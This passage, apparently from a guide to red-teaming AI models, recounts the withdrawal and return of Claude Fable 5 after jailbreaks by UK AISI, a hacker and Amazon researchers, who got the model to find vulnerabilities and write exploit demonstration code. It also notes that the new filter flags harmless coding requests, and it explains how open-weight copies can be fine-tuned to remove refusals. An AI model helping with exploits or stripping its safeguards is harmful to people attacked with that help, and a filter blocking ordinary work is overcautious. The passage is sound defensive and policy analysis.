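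Until the fix is live, only people who can help need to see the working attack. Afterwards, the bank can publish the type of attack, its cause and the affected dates, but leave out the text that made it work. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. That testing gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes in the fix.

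The tester closes the case when the fix passes on the live system and the regression suite includes the attack, its variants, and the harmless emails that the first fix blocked. She also adds the new route to her coverage grid, since other attacks may use it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In a post on the day of Fable 5's release, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Xander Davies of UK AISI said his team had developed a jailbreak for single questions in a few hours. The team extended it to some malicious tasks with several steps after two more days of work. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards within 48 hours of launch. Anthropic disputed his jailbreak in SecurityWeek.

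On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

#### Why the government acted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The legal basis was new because the department had previously treated remote access to software as outside export controls, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

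Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later said the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's later account doesn't connect the order with the hacker's claim or with UK AISI's jailbreak.

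Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, gave Congress the government's explanation for the order in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Unnamed officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full cyberattack abilities, and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

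Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak would score 0 on Anthropic's scale if these results are right, and near the top if the officials are right, although Anthropic published the scale only after the dispute. Anthropic described a test that someone with Amazon's report could repeat, while Kessler gave no results from the government's evaluation. On the public evidence, a filter change looks more proportionate than a withdrawal.

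#### What changed before the model returned

On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

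In between, Anthropic had trained a filter to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. It doesn't say how many attempts were made or how often reworded versions succeeded. In the bank example, the success rate of reworded versions showed that the fix was weak.

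The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic notifies the user and passes these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that tested a coding assistant built on Fable 5 in early June would need to test it again in July, because Opus 4.8 now answers some of the assistant's requests and may be vulnerable to different attacks.

### Open weights can't be recalled

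Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because people used it through services that Anthropic could shut off. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't delete or change those copies, or see how people use them.

The owner of a downloaded copy can avoid all five fixes. Filters and system prompts are separate from the weights, so the owner can leave them out, as with the DeepSeek model described earlier. The owner also decides which tools to connect. Retraining produces a new file that nobody has to use, and withdrawing the model only removes the official download.

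A new version still helps people who want protection, such as a bank that runs an open model itself. NIST lists two open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, released 59 days apart. Even if GLM-5.3 had blocked every known attack on GLM-5.2, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could still use those attacks on that copy.

Before release, the red team should therefore test the weights without filters and treat the result as the real level of protection. It should also fine-tune copies to remove their refusals, since an attacker with the weights can do the same. For the most severe harms, the most important result is how much the model could help someone after its refusals are gone.

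The number of attempts also matters more for open models. Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 tries. If a hosted service locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of success per account. With a private copy, the attacker can make 30,000 tries and has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that is acceptable for a hosted model may therefore be too high for an open one.

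A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. In the meantime, the developer can collect reports, run a bounty and retrain the model. Users of a hosted service can't run attack searches that need the weights, so the developer's team or trusted outsiders have to run those before publication. Open weights let many more researchers examine a model closely, as in the Gemma study, but what they find after publication can improve only later versions.
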